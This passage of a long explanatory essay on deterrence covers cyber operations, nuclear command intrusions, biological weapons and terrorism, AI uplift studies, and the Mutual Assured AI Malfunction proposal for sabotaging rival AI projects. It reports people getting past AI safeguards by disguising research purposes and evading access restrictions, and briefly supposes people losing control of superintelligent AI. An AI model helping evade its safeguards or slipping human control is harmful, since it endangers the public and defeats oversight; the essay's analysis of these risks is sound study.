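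Steven Pinker and others who believe that war has declined reply that great powers used to fight each other often but have gone more than seventy years without doing so. Clauset's test covers all interstate wars, so it could miss a real change confined to a handful of nuclear rivals. His result means the record is too short to prove a change, and he did not claim that none had happened.

In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked separately at how often states use force and how deadly their wars become. He found that states used force unusually often during the Cold War and less often from about when it ended, but that the tendency of wars to grow very large had not declined. Nuclear weapons alone cannot easily explain the drop in the use of force, because they existed both before and after it. A change in politics fits the timing better, although the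 stability-instability paradox would also predict frequent small conflicts during the Cold War.

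## Cyber operations between states

The datasets on disputes and wars record threats and uses of armed force, so they miss most of what rival governments now do to each other's computers. A cyber operation uses software to enter someone else's systems and steal information, interrupt a service or damage equipment. In the best-known case, Stuxnet, the United States and Israel sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until outsiders discovered the software in 2010. If states could do enough harm this way, they might deter each other just by threatening to hack, much as nuclear states do with missiles.

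### Why hacking can't assure destruction

Mutual assured destruction requires a retaliatory force that survives a first strike. A cyberattack on a power grid doesn't disarm the victim's hackers, who can work from almost any connected computer. But their access to the attacker's systems is easier to lose, because it may depend on a single software flaw that the attacker could fix at any time without knowing that they relied on it.

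The victim must also know whom to punish. William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) points out that a victim may not even know that an attack has occurred. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from an operation and lose 100 if the victim identified it and retaliated. If the chance of that is 50 percent, the attacker's expected loss is 50 and it holds back. If the chance is 10 percent, its expected loss is 10 and it goes ahead. Anonymity is more useful to spies and saboteurs than to a state that wants concessions, because the state's demands suggest who it is.

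Governments have plenty to lose from retaliation, but they can't promise restraint on behalf of volunteer hackers they don't control. In *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, the political scientists Lindsay and Gartzke (2016) recall that after Russian attacks overwhelmed websites in Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, people worried about "patriotic hackers" as well as governments.

Cyber weapons differ most sharply from nuclear weapons in what a state can show its rivals. A government can parade a missile without making it easier to stop, but if it reveals an exploit (a technique for using a particular flaw), the rival can fix the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, conclude that cyber operations are better used than threatened. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that a state can still signal resolve by deliberately giving up a valuable secret exploit.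 But the rival still has to guess what other exploits the state has.

Finally, defenders can undo much of the damage by restoring data and replacing equipment, and they can fix the vulnerability that let the attacker in. The attacker also can't be sure beforehand how much harm an attack will do. Cyber weapons therefore can't guarantee unacceptable damage in the way that a few surviving warheads can. But a victim can retaliate by other means. In 2011 the United States reserved the right to answer cyberattacks with "all necessary means", including military force.

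### Many small attacks and few large ones

Lindsay and Gartzke use this wider threat to explain why states hack each other often but cautiously. They say fear of nuclear retaliation sets an "upper bound" on cyber aggression, because no government wants to risk a nuclear state's response to a catastrophic attack on its infrastructure. Below that limit, rivals look for ways around each other's deterrents. China has spied on American companies and government agencies, and Russia interfered in the 2016 US presidential election, but neither action provoked a war. This resembles the stability-instability paradox, which Lindsay and Gartzke revisit in *Coercion through Cyberspace*.

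If fear of retaliation limits how destructive cyberattacks are, we would expect the most destructive ones to target states that can't hit back hard. Two prominent cases fit this pattern. Stuxnet damaged equipment in Iran, and in 2015 hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, a stronger state spent years cautiously probing a weaker one in both cases.

But the attackers also limited their strikes against weaker victims, so fear of retaliation probably doesn't fully explain their restraint. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke argues that cyberwar by itself can't conquer territory and can seldom coerce anyone. Turning off a rival's electricity achieves little unless an army is ready to exploit the blackout. On this view, a severe attack becomes more attractive once a conventional war has begun, even if the fear of retaliation hasn't changed.

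### How often do cyber operations escalate?

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) reviews research on large collections of cyber incidents, hacking during conventional wars, war games and survey experiments. None of this research links cyber operations to more violent crises, and in some cases the operations seem to have calmed a crisis. One explanation is that people react less emotionally to hacking than to more visible uses of force. Another is that the physical effects of hacking are usually limited and brief.

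However, governments presumably avoid the operations they think most likely to start a war, so the real incidents are not a random sample and are weak evidence of what would follow a much worse attack. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), which Robert Jervis co-wrote, distinguishes conditions in which cyber operations relieve pressure from those in which they could spark armed conflict.

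*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game that tested the worst case with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

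The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. For the rest, either both were true or neither was.

| Who could disable the other's nuclear command system | Team put its nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Team used its exploit in the second crisis | Team used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
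|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, about nine teams did, all of them with an exploit. Chance alone would put all nine in the two exploit groups less than once in 500 tries. The difference in nuclear alerts during the first crisis is much weaker evidence, since groups of about 29 teams could easily differ that much by chance.

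In the first crisis, 60 percent of players on the teams with only a vulnerability said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so in the second. Many theorists had expected the vulnerable side to panic and strike first. Players with an exploit tended to trust it too much, although the organisers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in equally uncertain terms. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second crisis anyway.

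The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them planned to use the hack. Nineteen of these combined it with other methods, such as air strikes.

The players faced no live opponent, and only about 16 percent claimed nuclear expertise. The organisers also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful. The results are therefore better evidence of how people reason when they believe they have such an exploit than of how often real cyber operations will escalate.

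### Hidden intrusions into nuclear command systems

Nuclear command systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. A state that secretly breaks into its rival's system gains an advantage that it would lose by revealing the breach. The rival, unaware of the breach, goes on making threats it may no longer be able to carry out.

Secretly hacking a rival's nuclear systems is dangerous because a state that expects fewer warheads to reach it will run a greater nuclear risk to win a crisis, as in Powell's model of missile defence. Unlike a missile defence, the intrusion is hidden, so the rival can't allow for it and may keep escalating in the belief that the other side will soon back down.

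If the rival discovers the intrusion, it might fire its weapons before it loses control of them. Gartzke and Lindsay think it might equally well compromise, because it has learned that it is weaker than it thought. They consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous, and the restraint of the vulnerable teams in the war game gives this view some support. However, some of those teams responded by automating retaliation or giving junior commanders launch authority. One team that had both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a cyberattack on the command system succeeded.

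Some evidence suggests that states want this ability. East German intelligence obtained documents about an alleged American programme called Canopy Wing, which included using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that such a plan would make sense only alongside an attack on the weapons themselves, because the enemy would eventually recover from the disruption.

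In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, however, Lindsay stresses how hard it is to reach these systems remotely and control them without being noticed. The United States has tried to disrupt North Korean missile tests by hacking, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but was still looking for ways to stop them in the summer of 2017. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes a worst case in which a state disables its rival's weapons and uses its temporary monopoly for blackmail. According to the paper, China's small arsenal is particularly exposed.

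Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its network. A few large hubs are efficient and easy to control, but an attacker might hope to cripple the whole network at once. Several independent hubs that can each do the job alone are much harder to disable together, unless they all share the same flaw, which is also a risk with missile launchers.

States also use some satellites and data centres for both nuclear and conventional missions, so an attacker who means only to hinder the enemy's air force may blind its nuclear warning system. Schneider considers attacks that corrupt data the most dangerous, because they undermine the information leaders rely on to make decisions.

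### Why more investment may eventually favour defenders

Whether hacking gets easier depends partly on who finds software flaws first. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is called a zero day, and Stuxnet used four of them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws.

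In their model, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and neither can find more than *N*. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker can expect to have this many zero days:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws, of which each side finds the same number. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

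| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero days | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a thin defensive line leaves gaps but a large enough army can cover the whole front.

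The last column is less encouraging for defenders, because an attacker who needs only one flaw will very likely still have one until the defender has found nearly all of them. The decline helps more against operations that need several flaws at once, as Stuxnet did.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that every flaw the defender finds gets fixed, but many users install updates late or never. If they fix only half of the flaws the defender finds, the attacker's supply of usable flaws keeps growing as both sides search more, from 1.8 when each side finds two flaws to 5 when each finds all ten. More searching eventually shrinks that supply only if users fix more than half. However, automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender.

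### AI and early access for defenders

AI has made this question urgent. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

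Giving defenders a head start is a form of denial, since it makes attacks less likely to succeed. It is less certain that this also deters attackers. They usually lose little when a cyberattack fails, so they may keep trying or turn to organisations that didn't get early access.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the benefit can also be brief. Suppose each side can find two of ten flaws, and a new tool lets the defender find eight. The attacker's expected number of zero days falls from 1.6 to 0.4. Once the attacker gets the same tool, the number returns to 1.6, unless the defender has used the time to find the last two flaws. If users have fixed only half of what the defender found, the attacker ends up with 4.8 usable flaws, far more than before the tool existed. Epoch AI's finding makes slow repairs more worrying, because a model that exploits flaws better than it finds them is especially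 useful against known flaws that haven't been fixed.

Restricted access did not last long. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. The safeguards can prolong the defenders' lead only until attackers get round them or obtain a comparable model without them. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, ordinary progress would have produced a similar ability to exploit vulnerabilities by about November 2026. Seven months is long enough to update a web browser, but many power stations and hospitals run equipment that their owners replace only every decade or two.

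## Biological weapons and destruction by small groups

Unlike most damage from a cyberattack, deaths from an epidemic cannot be undone. Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or natural toxins, and under the right conditions one attack could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. They are also far cheaper than nuclear weapons, and in 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 100 states could develop them. If great destructive power alone produced mutual deterrence, dozens of weak states could have achieved it decades ago.

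### Why biological weapons deter poorly

The political scientist Susan Martin argued that biological weapons would let even small states deter threats to their vital interests. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, disagreed, because deterrence requires an assurance of unacceptable damage, which biological weapons make possible but not certain.

Biological weapons are harder to use in retaliation than in a first strike. Their effects take days to appear and are harder to predict than the blast from a nuclear warhead, because they depend on wind, humidity and sunlight. An aggressor can wait for good conditions, but a retaliating state may have to accept whatever weather it gets. A contagious disease might also spread back to the country that released it. This problem is worse for the side that strikes second, because an aggressor can vaccinate its troops in advance.

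Vaccines, drugs and masks can reduce the harm from a biological attack, especially if the victim knows what is coming. A state that reveals which disease it has chosen therefore weakens its own threat, but it can't deter anyone if it reveals nothing. In the late 1960s North Korea reportedly became more aggressive because it thought its new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong American response. The Americans didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully, and North Korea backed down.

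The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main research institutes, defected to Britain, and British and American intelligence then doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities. The programme can't have done much to deter enemies who had so badly underestimated it. Koblentz describes Soviet plans to use the weapons against cities and farms, while nuclear missiles provided the deterrent.

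Secrecy also weakened control at home. In May 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev ordered an end to the development work. General Yury Kalinin, who ran much of the programme, had a loophole added to the order and then kept it from the directors of his institutes. Sagan expects this kind of behaviour from military organisations, and in this case it obstructed Gorbachev's order.

A victim may not know who attacked it, or whether anyone did. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific perspective on biological weapons and nuclear deterrence in the pandemic era* warns that governments might mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, or an attack for a natural outbreak, and that the first mistake could lead to nuclear escalation. A nuclear state can threaten to answer a biological attack with other weapons, but only if it can identify the attacker. Koblentz adds a possibility close to the stability-instability paradox: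 an aggressor might choose a disease that sickens people without killing many, hoping to stay below the level that would provoke nuclear retaliation.

Gallois had hoped that nuclear weapons would protect weak states from strong ones. American officials gave up biological weapons partly because they feared that such cheap and powerful weapons would spread. Even so, the number of states suspected of developing them had risen from four to thirteen by 2002. There is little sign that this made any of those states safer.

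### Aum Shinrikyo

Even a reckless government has territory and an army to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, also had property and money, but its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that the world was about to end. He taught that only his followers would survive and that they should hasten the end. Threatening such a group with massive retaliation may be useless, because it might welcome the resulting war.

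*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of that research, describes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* how the cult turned to mass killing after a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections. That year members sprayed what they hoped was a deadly toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport and Japan's parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. In 1993 the cult tried to spread anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

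The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on these weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain, and that it would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult had more success with chemistry, and its sarin attack on the subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

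The threat of punishment had some effect on Aum. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not revive the biological programme until 1992. It also avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, apparently because investigators might trace the purchase, and this probably contributed to the programme's failure. Asahara wanted to bring about the apocalypse, but he also wanted to avoid arrest before he could do so. Ordinary policing can therefore delay a group even when no threat would persuade it to give up its aims.

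Aum is only one case, and an unusual one, since its members also tried to find plans for an earthquake machine. Bleek attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might do better.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI took until 2008 to name a suspect, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

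A government can't base deterrence on an identification that takes seven years and remains in dispute. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the skill that Aum lacked, and his employer had given him access to the material. But he probably wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible, since some of the letters named anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin.

Nobody has yet combined that attacker's skill with Aum's aims. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) cites predictions by several senior public figures and political scientists of a mass-casualty terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Those deadlines have passed, and no terrorist has killed on that scale with any of these weapons.

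### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if atomic bombs had turned out to be easy to make. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery. His argument has five premises:

1. A discovery puts mass destruction within the reach of ordinary people.
2. Governments can't keep it secret. Scientists who want their colleagues to stop publishing have to explain why, and others will make the same discovery anyway.
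3. The materials are too common to ban.
4. In any large population, a few people would use the weapon whatever it cost them. Their motives might include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".
5. The police can't watch everyone closely enough to stop nearly every attempt.

If all five premises hold, many cities will probably be destroyed. Real atomic bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so the first and third premises are false for them. Bostrom thinks this was luck. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that no future discovery will satisfy all five, though he doesn't claim that one will.

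The chance that someone uses the weapon depends heavily on how many people have it. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year, independently of the others. If *n* people have it, the chance of at least one use in a year is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

| People with the weapon | Chance of at least one use in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
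| 1 million | 63% | Over 99.99% |

If the threat of prison or death deterred nine out of ten of the people who would otherwise use the weapon, the yearly chance of at least one use among a million owners would fall from 63 to 9.5 percent. At least one use within ten years would still be more likely than not. Fear would have to restrain every one of a million people in Bostrom's world, rather than the handful of governments in Waltz's argument.

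The harm from each use also matters. Bostrom considers a weapon that five moderately skilled people could make in a year. If it were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it were a disease that could kill billions from a single release, one successful team would be enough to destroy civilisation.

### Objections to the argument

The calculation treats skill and the wish to kill as unrelated. But people who spend years training as biologists usually have careers, families and colleagues, and the colleagues may notice warning signs. If this made capable people only a tenth as likely to attack as the example assumes, the yearly chance with a million of them would again be 9.5 percent. These safeguards can fail, though. Aum recruited scientists, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was an insider. The safeguards would also weaken if technology gave the same abilities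 to people without the training.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He also worries that planning around unlikely extremes produces bad policy. The record since Aum supports his first point. However, such data would give little warning of a sudden discovery, which is the case Bostrom has in mind.

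Defences can also improve. A first attack would prompt governments to restrict materials and develop countermeasures, and Bostrom accepts that affordable protection could end a period of vulnerability. Such improvements help most against weapons that do limited harm each time, and much less if the first use starts a pandemic.

Bostrom's remedy is extremely effective policing, along with a global authority that could make every state adopt it. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that such a system could protect a despotic government from rebellion, and that a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never lose power.

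Mass surveillance could lead to many false accusations even under an honest government. If one person in a million were planning an attack, the world's eight billion people would include about 8,000 plotters. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of innocent people would accuse about eight million, or a thousand for every plotter. Surveillance of citizens also does nothing to restrain the state that runs it. The Soviet Union watched its people closely and still ran a huge illegal biological weapons programme.

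### Is an armed society a polite society?

The saying "an armed society is a polite society" comes from a 1942 science-fiction story by Robert Heinlein. It applies the logic of mutual deterrence to individuals, who are supposed to behave better when anyone they provoke might shoot them. Researchers can test this in the United States by studying laws that make it easier to carry a concealed handgun.

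The economist John Lott argued in the 1990s that right-to-carry laws reduced crime, but a National Research Council panel found the evidence inconclusive in 2004. Most later research suggests that they increase crime. John Donohue and colleagues estimated in 2019 that ten years after a state passed such a law, its violent crime was 13 to 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. RAND's 2023 review of gun research also found evidence that these laws increase gun homicides. A 2022 study of more than 17 million Californians found that adults who lived with a handgun owner were more than twice as likely to die by homicide as neighbours in homes without guns. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence that the guns caused the difference.

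These findings are evidence against the saying as a general rule, but they are weak evidence about nuclear states. Many shootings begin as sudden quarrels, while governments have advisers, procedures and usually some time to think. Drawing first can also win a gunfight, but striking first doesn't prevent retaliation by a state with second-strike forces.

The analogy with guns is too optimistic about biological weapons in some ways. A gunman is usually present at the scene, so witnesses may identify him and an armed bystander might stop him. Someone who releases a disease could be far away before anybody falls ill, and owning a pathogen would not protect the victims. But a biological attack takes a long time to prepare, so sudden anger, which causes many shootings, would rarely lead to one. The scale of harm matters more than these differences. The United States still functions as a country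 with well over ten thousand gun homicides a year, but it could not if each of those killers had been able to kill thousands.

### Does AI lower the skill required?

Aum failed largely because it lacked skill, so it matters whether AI models can supply it. The best experimental evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

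With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out that AI had doubled the success rate. People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI made a much larger difference in biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 novices. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone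 than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that a chatbot can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second explanation in the records of the first trial: many participants lacked a workable plan. In one task, only 12 of the 56 participants with AI who had apparently chosen the right materials succeeded (21 percent), which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But their notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a workable combination of materials and method. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent, although they may also have been more capable. The 2025 models often gave wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

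Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect future trials to find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also argue against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route to it needs only basic laboratory skills. But nobody has published a trial of comparable size with the newest models, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

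AI companies have acted before the evidence was conclusive. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, which it called a precaution, and OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview went further. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, the model had probably crossed the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible" after adding safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers. Companies that test their own products may have reasons to play down the danger or exaggerate the products' power, so independent trials are valuable.

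Some of the known cases of suspected misuse involve trained scientists. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five biological cases in it. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists got around restrictions on where people could use Claude and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic closed their accounts but was unsure what they intended. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that many scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient.

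In Bostrom's argument, AI matters mainly because it could increase the number of people capable of an attack. If that number rose from 1,000 to 10,000, and each person still had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the yearly risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. The increase could be larger, because the newcomers would not have gone through the years of training and supervision that now keep most angry people away from dangerous materials.

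### Stopping attacks and limiting the harm

If some attackers don't fear punishment, governments have to rely more on denial. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a proposal for nine layers of defence. The analysts who proposed them think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state can usually get what it needs and so has to be deterred.

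DNA screening is one way to restrict materials. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies that can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. Screening works poorly if some companies skip it or if buyers can make the DNA on their own machines. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA production to a few closely monitored suppliers. Gounder points to gaps in American screening and in the rules for risky research. Even perfect screening would miss people who collect a pathogen from nature or, like the FBI's anthrax suspect, already work with it.

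Several imperfect safeguards can together greatly reduce the risk of an attack. Suppose a million capable people make an average of one serious attempt a year, and three safeguards each stop 80 percent of the attempts that reach them. Only 0.8 percent of attempts would succeed, and the yearly chance of at least one successful attack would fall from 63 to 0.8 percent. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a trusted insider might get past all three.

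Other measures reduce the harm after a release. Most diseases take several days to cause symptoms, so early detection gives doctors time to hand out antibiotics or vaccines. Vaccines can also protect people in advance, but each works against only one disease or a few related ones. Koblentz wrote in 2004 that a new vaccine usually took eight to ten years to develop. People must also agree to be vaccinated. In December 2002, with war against Iraq approaching, the United States launched a campaign to vaccinate soldiers and health workers against smallpox. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel but fewer than 40,000 civilians, against a goal of 440,000.

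Air filtration avoids some of these problems. A building that filters its air and keeps indoor pressure slightly higher than outside can keep out many airborne germs, whichever disease they cause and even if nobody has detected an attack. Koblentz thought such systems were promising but found that their cost made them rare outside the armed forces. Filters that clean indoor air can also reduce ordinary infections, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

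Defences against biological weapons are less likely than missile defences to frighten a rival, because hardly any state relies on biological retaliation for its safety. Secret research can still cause alarm, because scientists studying a defence may make small amounts of the weapon. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a small plant able to produce biological agents and had tested copies of Soviet bomblets. The agencies called the work defensive, but it raised doubts abroad about whether the United States was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. Koblentz therefore recommends that governments strengthen their defences openly and share them with other countries.

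## Advanced AI: mutual sabotage and wide access

Advanced AI raises worries about governments as well as small groups. A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, might be able to disarm its rivals. Some writers think rival states can prevent this by threatening to sabotage any such project. Others propose spreading powerful AI so widely that nobody could dominate the rest.

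### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the idea of mutual sabotage and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, one year would bring a decade of advances. Rivals have reason to fear both that the state running the project might lose control of the result, which would endanger everyone, and that it might keep control and gain weapons they could not match.

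They would therefore spy on the project and disable it if they judged it a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and watch their staff and buildings.
2. Hackers secretly spoil the training of a model, steal it, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre or its power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power station.
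5. The conflict widens to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

A government that expected this would see little point in trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff already exists, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

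To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary chatbot services. They would also discourage states from fortifying data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty discouraged missile defences. They think the standoff should last only until states can verify that their rivals' projects are safe.

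The plan also depends on keeping strong AI away from terrorists and small rogue states, because threats of sabotage might not deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, and a chip that crossed a forbidden border could shut itself down. Companies would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Although MAIM's name echoes MAD, the plan has little in common with Waltz's welcome for new nuclear states.

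### Closer to preventive attack than to retaliation

Mutual assured destruction threatens a state with punishment after it attacks, whereas MAIM threatens a state that is still developing advanced AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this pre-emption and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is closer to a preventive attack, because the rival need not be about to strike.

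Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, who developed the idea of virtual nuclear arsenals in the 1990s, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the superpowers were safe because neither could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM keeps the peace only while a first strike on the other side's data centres remains possible. Hardening data centres would therefore alarm a rival, even though hardening missile silos can calm one.

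Sabotage is also mainly deterrence by denial, since it takes away the project and little else. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, doubts that this is enough. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction.) Let *V* be what a government would gain by winning the race, *C* what it would lose by being sabotaged rather than never trying, and *p* the chance that sabotage works. Trying is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, so the threat deters only if:

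*p* > *V* ÷ (*V* + *C*)

The table sets *V* at 100. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the government loses if sabotaged | *C* | Chance of success that sabotage needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing it would have had anyway | 0 | Even certainty only makes it indifferent |
| The money spent on the project | 10 | Above 91% |
| Other valuable assets as well | 100 | Above 50% |
| Much of its economy | 400 | Above 20% |

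RAND critics of MAIM, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, are describing the top row when they say that a state loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. Abecassis thinks sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. A state would then have to threaten attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of war. Leaders who dislike risk might give up sooner than the formula implies, but leaders who fear that a rival will win might take greater risks.

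### MAIM and the conditions for nuclear deterrence

The table applies the six conditions for nuclear deterrence to MAIM, with sabotage in the place of retaliation.

| Condition | Does MAIM meet it? |
|---|---|
| The means of retaliation survive | Probably for missiles, less surely for hackers, who can lose their access |
| The victim can identify the attacker | Usually, if it can find the project |
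| The attacker has something to lose | Yes, if it relies on large data centres |
| Each side can see the other's capability | Poorly |
| Weapons are used only on orders | Doubtful, since people might lose control of the AI |
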